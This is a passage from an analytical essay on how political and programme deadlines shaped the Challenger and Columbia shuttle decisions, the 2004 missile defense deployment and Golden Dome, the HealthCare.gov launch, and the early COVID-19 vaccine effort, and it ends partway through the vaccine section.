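The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to launch Challenger to what she called the normalization of deviance. She rejected the view that managers knew the launch was dangerous and gambled with the crew's lives to stay on schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses her term for the acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen.

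NASA came to accept O-ring erosion gradually. Engineers had designed the O-rings not to erode. When erosion appeared, they analyzed it, found that the seals still had a margin of strength, and judged the damage acceptable. The next time, they had already seen erosion on a shuttle that returned safely. After several more flights, they no longer considered it a deviation. Marshall's booster office stopped reporting it as an anomaly, even though more than half of the flights since early 1984 had shown erosion or leakage in these joints. No one had to break a rule or knowingly accept a high risk. NASA had become used to pure oxygen in much the same way before the Apollo 1 fire.

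A run of safe flights is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Mulloy pointed to 24 successes. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, NASA would have had a 79 percent chance (0.99^24) of completing 24 without one. Even at 1 in 25, the chance would have been 38 percent. NASA therefore could not tell from the record whether the shuttle was fairly safe or very dangerous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, objected to treating past erosion as reassurance when it was "a clue that something was wrong."

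The managers' behavior before the accident mostly supports Vaughan's account. The readiness documents suggest that neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's thought the erosion was critical. In tests, O-rings had still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of them, and Thiokol's managers found this reassuring the night before the launch. Her account fits less well with the fact that Mulloy knew he was waiving a launch constraint, or that he and Reinartz decided not to pass on a serious objection from Thiokol, which built the boosters. The commission criticized Marshall's managers for a habit of keeping problems to themselves. They may have believed the launch was safe and still have avoided hearing from people who might disagree.

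The two explanations give the schedule different roles. If the managers gambled, the schedule mattered on the night of January 27, when they weighed it against a danger they recognized. On Vaughan's account, the schedule did most of its harm earlier, and by that night the managers no longer saw much danger. Feynman described how, when engineers cannot work fast enough to meet the original safety criteria, they alter the criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that flights can be certified in time. The remedies also differ, since replacing reckless managers would do little good if honest successors would get used to the same O-ring damage.

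### Columbia and February 19, 2004

Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, while returning from a 16-day research flight, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The flight was unrelated to the International Space Station, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a space station deadline more than a year away had affected the flight's managers.

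NASA planned to launch Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and in 2001 NASA adopted a plan to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress by showing that it could keep to a budget and a timetable. If it failed, it risked losing their support for expanding the station. Sean O'Keefe had proposed the plan as a senior official in the White House budget office before he became NASA's administrator.

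The launch date for Node 2, February 19, 2004, began as an ordinary estimate. A review had recommended saving money by flying to the space station only four times a year, and managers arrived at the date when they rearranged the missions to fit. By all accounts it was realistic, and managers assumed they could move it if they had to. It became a political deadline when the work fell behind schedule but the date stayed fixed. The Board traced the pressure to NASA's credibility on budgets and did not attribute it to the presidential election that November.

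By late summer 2002, technical problems and other delays had left NASA with ten flights to prepare and launch in less than 16 months. Space station missions had to fly in a set order, so a delay to one delayed those behind it. One employee said that a slip of a week could grow into a couple of months. Four of the flights were due in the last five months, a workload the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared to the one just before the Challenger accident. NASA also had fewer orbiters available than it did then, because Discovery was in long-term maintenance.

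Every month the shuttle and station managers briefed O'Keefe on how many days of schedule margin they had left before the Node 2 launch, usually devoting more than half of their slides to it. They also listed the ways they were recovering time. They had reduced some station tests and some structural inspections of the shuttle, and had arranged for more tasks to run in parallel. Staff would work through the winter holidays, and a third shift would start in March 2003. By December 2002 managers expected Node 2 to launch between March 19 and April 19, 2004, but the same slide still listed February 19 as the target.

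NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver with a clock counting down to February 19, 2004. Employees found it funny because they thought the date was impossible to meet, but they understood from it what headquarters cared about.

### The October foam strike

On October 7, 2002, a piece of foam about a foot long broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. It came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. The piece that later hit Columbia came from the same part of its own tank. NASA had declared an in-flight anomaly each time it had previously noticed foam loss from this area. Before the next launch, engineers then had to fix the problem or show that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew.

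A group of imaging specialists recommended doing the same again. Shuttle managers instead assigned an "action" to the team responsible for the tank, asking it to find the cause and propose a fix. The answer was due on December 5, although the next launch was planned for November 10. Managers later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight, so NASA flew both missions without an answer.

At the readiness review for the November flight, managers accepted a case for flying that the Board called seriously flawed. One slide contained the incorrect claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The Board found that the ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable images, about 10 percent. At that rate, the chance of losing foam on at least one of the next two flights was about 19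 percent.

Managers had a reason not to delay the November flight. If it slipped past early December, the crew waiting on the station would exceed the agreed limit of 180 days in orbit, and NASA would miss the Node 2 date. The Board wrote that the schedule "appears to have influenced" their decision. But managers had been growing used to foam damage for two decades. In 1992, long before the February 19 deadline existed, NASA had already deemed foam damage an accepted flight risk and launched a shuttle before resolving an open foam anomaly. The deadline probably reinforced NASA's existing habit of flying despite foam damage.

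After foam hit Columbia, NASA engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but the program's leaders declined to obtain any. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, was also responsible for preparing the next launch. She looked up the rationale managers had accepted in October for flying with the foam problem and wrote to the shuttle program's manager, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." The Board found that most of her inquiries concerned the next flight. If the October rationale was unsound, NASA might have to delay that launch, which would also delay Node 2.

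### Who felt the pressure

The Board asked NASA's staff whether they had been under undue pressure to meet the Node 2 date. Various senior managers firmly said no. People working on the shuttle and station said there was considerable pressure, and some feared it might compromise safety. Several had raised the subject with the Board unprompted. One worker doubted that people had enough time to solve problems correctly, and another thought the schedule probably affected decisions subconsciously. The Board concluded that the weight of the evidence supported the workforce.

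The senior managers may have sincerely considered the date flexible, since they had assumed that a delay would be acceptable if circumstances required it. But their subordinates saw the countdown clock, and their bosses praised them for every day they saved. Nobody wanted to be the one to say that NASA could not meet the date.

The Columbia managers' mistaken denials are a reason to treat the denials collected by the Rogers Commission with some caution. But the two sets of denials concerned different questions. A person knows whether the White House called, and is much less likely to know how far a deadline has shaped the judgment of everyone below. The Columbia Board could also check the managers' statements against charts, emails and a screensaver, while nobody has produced a comparable document showing White House pressure to launch Challenger.

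The Board was more confident that the pressure existed than that it had caused the accident. It wrote that the commitment to launch Node 2 on February 19, 2004, had influenced many decisions before Columbia's launch and "may well have subtly influenced" how NASA handled the two foam strikes. It recommended that NASA match its flight schedule to its resources, regularly check the added risk of meeting deadlines, and create an independent technical authority. NASA launched Node 2 in October 2007, more than three and a half years late. The White House and Congress were still paying for the station, though the loss of a second crew gave them reasons to forgive the delay that they would not otherwise have had.

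## Fielding US missile defense by the end of 2004

An American missile interceptor failed in a test over the Pacific on December 11, 2002, when the part meant to hit the target did not separate from its rocket. Five days later, President George W. Bush signed *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-23* (2002), directing the Pentagon to begin deploying the missile defense system in 2004, the year he would run for reelection. The Pentagon could meet that date without showing that the system worked, because only tests or a war would reveal an interceptor's faults.

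### Hitting a warhead in space

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to stop a few long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars track the missile after its engines burn out. Operators then fire an interceptor, a rocket that carries a small "kill vehicle" above the atmosphere and releases it. The kill vehicle finds the warhead with infrared sensors and steers into its path. It carries no explosive and destroys the warhead by colliding with it. At a closing speed of 7 kilometers per second, a timing error of a thousandth of a second amounts to 7 meters, enough to miss.

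The kill vehicle must also tell the warhead from decoys. No air slows light objects in space, so a balloon can travel alongside a warhead and may look much like it. Unlike a defender in a war, testers know which decoys the target carries and roughly when it will launch. They also have to choose flight paths that keep debris away from people.

The early tests were easier than a real attack in other ways. According to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Systems Not Ready for Action, Pentagon Says*, Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing, said that the target carried a transmitter that helped the system track it, that the intercepts took place at unrealistically low altitudes, and that the interceptor's booster accelerated more slowly than the final version would.

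### Some defense or none

The missile defense system had hit its target in five of eight attempts when Bush announced its deployment. He planned to field up to 20 ground-based interceptors by the end of 2005, 16 in Alaska and four in California. The Arms Control Association's *Bush to Deploy 'Modest' Missile Defense in 2004* reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued a basic system would be better than nothing. He wanted to deploy one and improve it in stages instead of waiting 20 years for a finished system, but he also warned against overselling it. Bush's directive cited North Korea's missiles and a 1999 law that made it US policy to deploy an effective national defense "as soon as is technologically possible."

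The military can learn things by fielding a system that it can't learn in a laboratory, such as how soldiers operate the equipment and how it survives an Alaskan winter. The Pentagon had begun building a test site at Fort Greely, Alaska, in 2001, but it had no plans to launch test interceptors from there, which weakened the argument that deployment would be a good test.

Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, said in his *Statement of Senator Levin on President Bush's Decision to Field Missile Defenses* (2002) that the plan "violates common sense" because it would deploy systems before anyone had shown that they worked. The radar meant to help tell warheads from decoys would also not be ready until the fall of 2005. Until then, the system would depend largely on older satellites and an upgraded radar in the Aleutian Islands that faced west and could not track missiles from the Middle East.

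Rumsfeld's argument is strongest if a weak defense costs little and leaders know that it is weak. Leaders who overestimate it might take risks they would otherwise avoid. The Arms Control Association reported that in March 2003 a Pentagon official told senators the system would have a 90 percent chance of shooting down a North Korean missile the following year. Five hits in eight test attempts is a success rate of 63 percent. At that rate, firing two interceptors at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to 86 percent and firing three would raise it to 95 percent, but only if each interceptor's chance of success was independent of the others' and an attack resembled the tests.

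### The proposed testing exemption

US law requires a major weapon to complete operational testing, under conditions that resemble real combat, before it goes beyond low-rate initial production. The administration's fiscal 2004 budget contained a provision that appeared to exempt missile defense. This would have been the first formal exemption for a major weapon, according to *Missile Defense Waiver Sought* (Schrader, 2003).

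Levin attacked the provision at a Senate hearing on March 18, 2003. Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, replied that the department had not intended to waive operational testing. Ronald Kadish, who directed the Missile Defense Agency, called it "a funding issue, not an operational issue," in testimony that the Acronym Institute reproduced. He said he wanted to be able to spend the program's money on all parts of the deployment as well as tests. Levin asked them to reword the provision.

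Congress did not grant the exemption from the testing law, but it gave Kadish the flexibility he had asked for by letting the agency pay for fielding out of its research budget. The law did little to slow the deployment because it restricts production beyond an initial batch but does not stop the Pentagon from putting that batch into silos. According to the Arms Control Association, some Democrats objected that the planned number of interceptors was too large to count as an initial batch.

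### The date held and the tests slipped

In January 2003 the agency canceled its next two intercept tests. An official said it might still conduct up to five before the deployment, scheduled for the end of the fiscal year on September 30, 2004, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon to delay missile intercept testing until fall* (2003). It conducted none, partly because the new booster was still not ready. The Pentagon had once planned to use that booster in intercept tests in early 2001.

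Crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo at Fort Greely in July 2004. The initial defense consisted of five interceptors and a fire control system, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Missile Defense Agency attempted its next intercept test in mid-December, six weeks after Bush won reelection. A software fault shut the interceptor down just before launch. In February 2005 another interceptor stayed in its silo because a support arm did not retract properly.

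Both failures were simple faults that engineers can usually fix quickly once a test exposes them, and neither showed whether a kill vehicle could hit a warhead. The Pentagon had not formally declared the system operational by the end of 2004, although the agency's current director, Heath Collins, dates its operation from that year.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a March 2006 audit, has the best evidence that the deadline affected the engineering. GAO found that time pressure had led the Missile Defense Agency to develop, produce and field the ground-based system at the same time, before testing it from end to end. The performance of some interceptors was questionable because the program had given too little attention to quality control. On two projects it was not yet fielding, an airborne laser and a faster interceptor, the agency was more careful, proving each technology before committing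 to the next step.

This comparison isolates the effect of the deadline better than most evidence about political deadlines because all three projects had the same managers, but it is imperfect because the projects were at different stages. Careful development did not guarantee a useful weapon, and the Pentagon later canceled the other two projects.

### Retrofits and the test record

Producing interceptors while still developing them proved expensive. GAO found, in an audit described by SpaceNews, that the first interceptors needed "extensive and expensive" retrofits. The agency was already producing an improved version when a design problem appeared in it. Production stopped, and the cost of confirming through flight tests that it worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion.

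The intercept tests since 1999 fall into distinct runs of success and failure. The table leaves out a 2007 attempt in which the target malfunctioned.

| Period | Intercept attempts | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to February 2005 | 2 | 0 |
| 2006 to 2008 | 3 | 3 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014 to 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

The later tests were harder. One in 2019 launched two interceptors at a single target, as operators would in a real attack. The overall success rate of 60 percent therefore understates how much the system has improved, but four successes in nine years are too few to show that it is reliable.

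Operators can compensate for an unreliable interceptor by firing several. If each interceptor had a 60 percent chance of hitting and failures were independent, four would have a 97 percent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.4^4). But a design fault shared by all four could make them all miss, and firing more interceptors with the same fault would not correct for it. Building many interceptors before testing the design makes such a fault more likely.

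Government reviewers have disagreed about what the tests show. In early 2016 the Pentagon's test office judged that the system could defend the country against a limited attack from North Korea or Iran. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that GAO found the flight tests insufficient to demonstrate a useful defense.

The 2004 date explains less about the program's later troubles. The Pentagon canceled a redesigned kill vehicle in 2019 after its costs had more than tripled. Experts inside and outside the program had repeatedly warned of technical problems, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*. Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) describes the agency's subsequent plan to field a new interceptor by 2028, which again overlapped design with production. Collins told senators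 in April 2026 that the interceptor's first flight test would be in 2029. In *Missile Defense* (2020), GAO credited the agency with reducing such overlap, but the practice lasted long after the deadline that had encouraged it.

### Did the election set the date?

Representative Tom Allen, a Democrat, said in 2002 that the choice of an election year reflected "all politics and little defense." Bush had made missile defense a signature promise of his 2000 campaign (CNN, 2002). The September 30 target fell about five weeks before the vote. In August 2004 Bush praised the newly installed interceptor in a speech at a Boeing plant in Pennsylvania, a state both parties were trying to win.

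These facts show that the deployment was politically useful to Bush, but not that he chose the date for that reason. Rumsfeld had proposed the approach in August 2002, and the Pentagon had already been working toward a test site in Alaska by about 2004. The end of a fiscal year is an ordinary government deadline. The Washington Times (2004) reported little fanfare and no ribbon-cutting ceremony at the Pentagon when the system was nearly in place, but that account appeared after the election, so it offers little evidence about the campaign.

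An electoral motive is therefore plausible but undocumented. GAO's finding about time pressure doesn't depend on it, because the same deadline would have left just as little time for testing if it had been chosen to deter North Korea.

### Golden Dome and January 2029

The political origin of the current deadline is much clearer. On May 20, 2025, President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a planned defense against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles that would include interceptors in space. In his *Remarks on United States Missile Defense and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), he called it a campaign promise and said it should be "fully operational before the end of my term," which ends on January 20, 2029. When reporters asked whether military commanders had requested it, he said he had suggested it and they had loved the idea.

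The evidence about the November 2028 election is thinner. CNN's Bertrand and Cohen reported in *Pentagon schedules first major test for Golden Dome missile defense system* that the Pentagon had scheduled the test for the fourth quarter of 2028, just before the vote. An unnamed defense official told them that the timing suggested "they want a win to point to in November." This was the official's interpretation, not a description of an order or a document. Trump can't run again, although a success could help his party. Any program due by January 2029 would also probably hold a major test in 2028, regardless of the election.

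The Pentagon has kept the date and reduced what it will deliver by then. Michael Guetlein, the general in charge, said in September 2026 that a first stage would be complete by 2028, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). It would connect existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. Next-generation technologies would follow by 2035. This plan is much more believable than the one Trump announced, but it would leave most of his promise to later presidents.

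Guetlein had promised senators an operational capability by the summer of 2028 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). If the major test is still set for the fourth quarter, the Pentagon could declare the system operational before fully testing it, much as it fielded untested interceptors in 2004. The new ground-based interceptor will not have flown by then, so defense against long-range missiles would have to rely on the existing interceptors.

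Program officials had held two tests by August 2026. The tests were meant to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein called one of them the most complex integrated missile defense test the country had carried out, but said it was "a fraction" of what the 2028 goal requires, as reported in Aerospace America's *Guetlein* (2026). The space-based interceptors have passed the first of four planned milestones, which covered design and component tests. Guetlein has said he will not buy them if they prove unaffordable. The option to drop the interceptors, the riskiest part of the program, protects the schedule without requiring anyone to deploy them untested.

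Outsiders have had trouble checking the plan. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, estimated that a system fulfilling Trump's original order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over 10 years and says outside estimators misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth exempted Golden Dome from the usual oversight of expensive weapons. He also ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's test office shortly after the office disclosed that it would oversee the program's testing. A Senate panel responded by directing the office to assess Golden Dome (Capaccio 2025, *Senate Panel Wants Embattled Test Office To Evaluate Golden Dome*).

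GAO (2026) audited the missile-tracking satellites that Golden Dome is expected to depend on. According to the Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space's *GAO flags risks in Space Development Agency’s missile-tracking satellite program*, GAO's recommendations included more rigorous checks of whether the technology is ready and a single schedule for the whole satellite network. Without such a schedule, the Pentagon will find it hard to know how much time it has to spare before 2028.

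## HealthCare.gov and the October 1, 2013 opening date

HealthCare.gov began to fail less than two hours after it opened, so its faults were obvious at once, unlike a missile interceptor's. The government had picked the opening date itself and could probably have changed it lawfully.

### Which dates the law fixed

The Affordable Care Act, which President Barack Obama signed on March 23, 2010, required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. People could buy it through an exchange, a marketplace for comparing private plans and applying for subsidies. The U.S. Code required each state to establish an exchange by January 1, 2014. Its provision *State flexibility in operation and enforcement of Exchanges and related requirements* required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to run the exchange in any state that did not.

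The Affordable Care Act gave the HHS secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, until July 1, 2012, to choose the date enrollment would start. HHS chose October 1, 2013, and wrote the date into a regulation, which FindLaw reproduces.

| Date | What had to happen | Fixed by | Who could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2013 | Enrollment opens | Regulation | HHS |
| December 15, 2013 | Last day to choose a plan for January 1 coverage | Regulation | HHS |
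| January 1, 2014 | Exchanges in operation | Statute | Congress |
| March 31, 2014 | First enrollment period ends | Regulation | HHS |

HHS could amend its own rules quickly. Only days before the December 15 deadline, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that built the website, extended it to December 23 in an interim rule (CMS, 2013).

The Act told Sebelius to decide the opening date by July 1, 2012, but didn't say whether she could revise it later, so a critic might have argued that she could not. The December rule did not settle the point because it changed a different date. However, CMS had already moved the website's planned opening once, in mid-2012, from July 1 to October 1, 2013.

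### Where the time went

CMS and its parent department, HHS, had 42 months between the signing of the law and the opening. The fullest account of how they used that time is a study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, whose staff interviewed 86 officials, employees and contractors and reviewed thousands of documents.

The Affordable Care Act required a simple website for browsing insurance plans by July 1, 2010, and a small team built it in three months for about $17 million. Staff later said this early success may have led them to underestimate the work needed for the full site, which had to check each applicant's identity, income and citizenship against other agencies' records.

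HHS expected most states to run their own exchanges, leaving as few as eight for the federal site. Some states decided they were too small to run one, and others wanted no involvement with the law. Pallarito (2013) reported in *U.S. gives states more time to set up health insurance exchanges* that HHS kept giving states more time to choose. Alabama's governor complained in October 2012 that HHS had not given him enough information to decide. CMS did not know until January 2013 that at least 34 states would use its site, and the final number was 36.

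The presidential election of November 2012 probably delayed the work as well. CBS News' *Did White House Obamacare guidance stop ahead of 2012 election?* counted 109 proposed rules and guidance documents on the HHS website from 2010 to the end of August 2012, then none until late November. An HHS official said the administration had stopped issuing proposed rules until after the vote. A White House spokesman replied that HHS alone set its timetable and that the campaign had not influenced it.

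A later Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Japan Times as *White House delayed rules before election* (2013), found a wider pattern in which some agency officials were ordered to hold back proposals on health, the environment and worker safety, in some cases for up to a year. The administration called any such delays coincidental, but seven current and former officials told the Post that the motives for many of them were clearly political (Common Dreams, 2013).

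The pause is well documented. HHS had been issuing nearly four documents a month, so a gap of almost three months is unlikely to be chance, though agencies often publish rules in batches. The evidence of a political motive comes mostly from unnamed officials. But California Healthline's *White House Expected To Release Several ACA Rules After Election* cited a Politico report from election week that the administration had slowed the rules to avoid controversy. That report came out before the website failed, so the claim was not an excuse for the failure.

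It is less certain how much the pause hurt the website. One of CBS's sources said that CGI Federal, the main contractor, did not get its final technical requirements until May 2013 and had to redo about a third of its work. But the requirements were also late for other reasons. Another contractor told the inspector general's staff that regulations had already "slowed to a trickle" while everyone waited for the Supreme Court to rule on the Act in June 2012. CMS also kept revising its policies when states objected. If the reporting is right, Obama's campaign slowed the project down, rather than rushing it as people usually worry elections will, and the opening date did not change.

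CGI had warned CMS in weekly reports since February 2012 that late requirements were delaying the work. CMS was still deciding basic questions, such as whether one family member or all of them had to prove their identity. The board that was supposed to approve changes often canceled its meetings, and staff added work to CGI's contract without the authority to do it, which led to a $28 million overrun. CGI also made mistakes. It never hired enough specialists in the unfamiliar database CMS had told it to use, and some of its programmers worked from outdated versions of the code.

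No one was clearly in charge. CMS had awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to another report by the HHS Office of Inspector General. When investigators asked who led the project, staff named four different divisions and several positions that nobody held. The White House's chief information officer had recommended appointing a chief executive in late 2011. In early 2013 CMS gave the role to its chief operating officer, who already had a full-time job, and did not formally announce the appointment. CMS believed it was coordinating the contractors' pieces into a working system itself, but few of its staff had done this on a project that large.

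### Eighteen warnings

CMS received 18 documented warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. The best known came from the consulting firm McKinsey, which gave four briefings to senior White House and HHS officials between March 28 and April 8, 2013, according to The Day's *Consultants warned of risks before HealthCare.gov's launch*. Sebelius and the CMS administrator, Marilyn Tavenner, attended one of the briefings.

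McKinsey's main slide, which the radio station KMUW (2013) published, listed changing requirements, too little time for testing, heavy reliance on contractors, and stages that overlapped instead of following one another. Nextgov's *Consultants warned administration about flawed HealthCare.gov business plan* (2013) says the consultants thought a project of this size should define everything before design began and open gradually after testing.

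Administration officials later said that McKinsey had not reviewed the site's technology and that they had acted on its advice. But Henry Chao, who led the technical work at CMS, testified that he never saw the McKinsey review, according to Employee Benefit Adviser's *Obamacare consultants warned HHS of ACA website failure*. Another firm, TurningPoint, wrote 11 harsh technical reports that went only to the technical staff. Executives therefore knew the plan was risky and the technical staff knew the software was poor, but few people had read both sets of warnings.

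CMS had asked CGI for a tool, a small part of the site, that would let people create accounts before enrollment opened. The tool failed in July, when staff found 105 defects in it a week after its due date. By August some staff were discussing whether to scrap the whole site and start again. CMS instead assigned 60 more people to the 51 already working on the site. It also postponed the Spanish-language site, the small-business exchange and a tool for viewing plans without filling in a full application.

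The parts arrived too late for complete end-to-end testing, in which testers do everything a customer would, from creating an account to choosing a plan. The HHS Office of Inspector General has direct evidence that CMS went ahead anyway because of the date. The technical team said that launching on time had taken priority over testing for and fixing performance problems, and one official described the launch itself as a test.

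Sebelius later told Congress that "we did not adequately do end-to-end testing," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *HealthCare.gov*. The contractors blamed CMS for not spending months testing their pieces together, The Washington Times (2013) reported. Before the launch, though, they had sworn that the site would work. In testimony quoted in *Testing Faulted in Web Site Disaster* (Ramel, 2013), CGI's Cheryl Campbell said more time would have been better. Her company had not asked for any, assuming that CMS would refuse because the White House had publicly promised October 1.

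On September 24, a week before the opening, CMS's chief information security officer warned that the core of the system did not reasonably meet the agency's security requirements, citing a lack of testing. The chief information officer normally signed the authorization to operate, but he, Tavenner and the chief operating officer decided that this one needed a more senior signature, and Tavenner signed it on September 27. The authorization was in effect a waiver, valid for six months instead of the usual one to three years, and it required CMS to finish the security tests in that time.

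A limited test on September 26 showed that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned. CMS officials drove straight to the offices of Terremark, which supplied the computers, and asked it to double the capacity in 72 hours. Terremark met the request by renting planes to bring in equipment meant for other customers. By September 30, a CMS official was reporting that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

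In 2013, CMS's leaders never formally discussed a delay, perhaps partly because of the legal misunderstanding and the fear of repeal described earlier. Some staff may have expected a last-minute postponement like the one for Medicare's drug website.

### October 1

On the first day, 250,000 people were on the site at once, five times as many as officials had expected, and only six people managed to choose a plan. The administration blamed heavy traffic, but the software was also badly flawed. Some operations that should have needed one or two database requests made more than 100.

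The worst bottleneck was the login system. The contractor QSSI, which built it, said it had not known that every visitor would have to create an account. It had expected many people to browse plans without one, using a tool that CMS had postponed. CMS officials later said that this tool would have required an account too. A full end-to-end test would probably have exposed the misunderstanding. Programmers could not see how bad the rest of the site was until they had repaired the login.

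A government shutdown began the same morning and lasted 16 days. It cut key CMS offices to about a third of their usual staff.

### Management or the deadline?

The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the project had faced a high risk of failure from the start because the technology was complex, the deadline was fixed, and the mission, scope and funding were uncertain. But it also blamed HHS and CMS for many missteps, the most critical being the lack of clear leadership. Some CMS technical staff thought this criticism was too harsh because any organization would have struggled to build such a complex system by a fixed date.

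CMS's second enrollment period is a rough test of the two explanations. It was due to open on November 15, 2014, and CMS began planning on April 1. Managers cut about half of the proposed features at the start. From October 7 they changed the code only to fix problems found in testing. The agency worked much better than the year before, so a fixed date did not make failure inevitable. But the second year was easier in some ways, because CMS already had a working website and had learned from the first attempt.

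The two causes also made each other worse. Poor management used up the spare time in the schedule, and because the opening date stayed fixed, the delays left less time for testing. With a later date, the same managers might have found the faults before the public did.

### The repair

On October 22, HHS announced that the management expert Jeffrey Zients would lead the repair. The White House recruited engineers from leading technology companies, and CMS hired QSSI to coordinate the contractors. Policy staff, programmers and contractors began working together in one operations center in Maryland. They had so few monitoring tools at first that, according to one engineer, they often learned from CNN that the site was down.

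HHS promised that the site would work smoothly for the vast majority of users by the end of November. CMS's leaders at the operations center did not help choose that date, so the repair also had something close to a political deadline. They met the deadline, and the site went from working 42 percent of the time in early November to more than 90 percent by the end of the month. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by December 28, and 5.4 million had by the end of the first enrollment period in spring 2014.

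The recovery was expensive and incomplete. CMS originally valued its six main contracts at $464 million but put them at $824 million by early 2014, partly because it had added requirements. CMS also paid CGI for time spent correcting defects. In February 2014 the system still could not resolve 2.6 million of the 2.9 million cases in which an applicant's information did not match government records or could not be checked against them.

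Recovery was possible because programmers could repair the website while people were using it, which was impossible with Challenger's boosters after ignition. The failure was also too public to ignore, and people had until late December to sign up for coverage from January 1. Opening with incomplete security tests was riskier than opening with a slow website, because CMS could not have taken back stolen personal records. That decision seems to have done no harm in the first weeks, since Chao said in November 2013 that he knew of no successful attack.

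### Could CMS have opened it differently?

A two-month delay would probably have been legal. The administration postponed or changed several other parts of the Act before and during the first enrollment period, as the Congressional Research Service (2017) describes. With the December extension, opening on December 1 would have left people about three weeks to choose a plan for January 1. Many had little more time than that anyway, because the site worked so badly before December. The public might not have minded much, since a Kaiser Family Foundation survey found that 62 percent of Americans did not know the exchanges were opening on October 1. HHS's rules, explained in the Federal Register (2012), also allowed late enrollment in exceptional circumstances.

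Two more months under the same management might not have produced a working site. CMS had already gained three months by moving the opening from July to October, and it kept changing the requirements well into 2013. Its leaders did not know how bad the site was, and the outside engineers who repaired it came because it had failed publicly. A delay would have helped most if CMS had used it for end-to-end testing.

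One HHS official said that "launching to 300 million Americans on day one was a crazy idea," but opening in a few states first would have meant amending the regulation, which required every exchange to start enrolling people on October 1. Limiting the number of people on the site at once, as CMS later did with an online "waiting room," probably would not have required an amendment. After two months of repairs, the site could handle more than 35,000 users at a time, about a seventh of the number on the first day. Some first-day users were probably trying again after an error, but even the repaired site would probably have needed a limit that day.

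A smaller first version looks like the best of these options. The U.S. Code's minimum functions for an exchange include a website for comparing plans, a telephone hotline and a cost calculator, and the statute did not require any of them to work before January 1. CMS could have opened on October 1 with a simple site for comparing plans, taken applications on paper, and added online enrollment once it worked. This would have kept the president's promised date and arguably satisfied the regulation. Later in October, CMS did add a basic comparison tool that did not require an account.

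McKinsey had warned that the call centers would not work properly if the online system was malfunctioning, so the paper route would have required CMS to set up a separate way to process applications, which would have taken time. CMS would have had to choose the smaller version by about the spring of 2013, when nobody clearly had the authority to make that decision.

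## COVID-19 vaccines and the November 2020 election

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine on December 11, 2020, 38 days after the presidential election. President Donald Trump had wanted one before the vote. The FDA had decided to ask for a period of safety follow-up that made this impossible, and it kept to that standard even though the White House delayed publishing it for about two weeks.

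### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

A vaccine typically takes 10 years or longer to develop, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020). On May 15, 2020, the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defense departments. The program aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, so its official target date fell after the election.

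Companies normally wait for trial results before they manufacture a vaccine in bulk, because they would have to throw the doses away if the vaccine failed. Under Operation Warp Speed, they started during the trials, and the government took on some of the financial risk and ordered doses in advance. Pfizer, which paid for its own trials, had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses that depended on FDA authorization.

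This was a form of concurrency, but unlike the Pentagon's missile interceptors, the vaccine doses stayed in storage until the trial results came in. A failed vaccine would therefore have wasted money without harming patients.

The companies also overlapped their trials. Phase 1 usually tests a vaccine's safety in fewer than 100 people, and phase 3 tests in thousands whether it prevents disease. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that every company that had begun phase 3 did so before completing phase 1. One company said it spent three weeks reviewing phase 2 data before moving on, instead of the usual six months. All of them still collected early safety and antibody data from a small group before starting large trials.

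At least half of the vaccine companies had not finished certain animal studies before they began testing in people. They relied on data from similar vaccines or ran the studies alongside the human trials. One company did not look for the lowest effective dose and acknowledged that it might be giving people more than they needed. But the government did not authorize any of the vaccines without a phase 3 trial.

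### Pressure for a vaccine before November 3

In August 2020, Trump said "it wouldn't hurt" to have a vaccine by election day, though he also said he wanted one quickly to save lives. In a tweet on August 22, he accused the FDA of stalling vaccines and treatments until after the vote. In early September, he said a vaccine might come "before a special date. You know what date I'm talking about."

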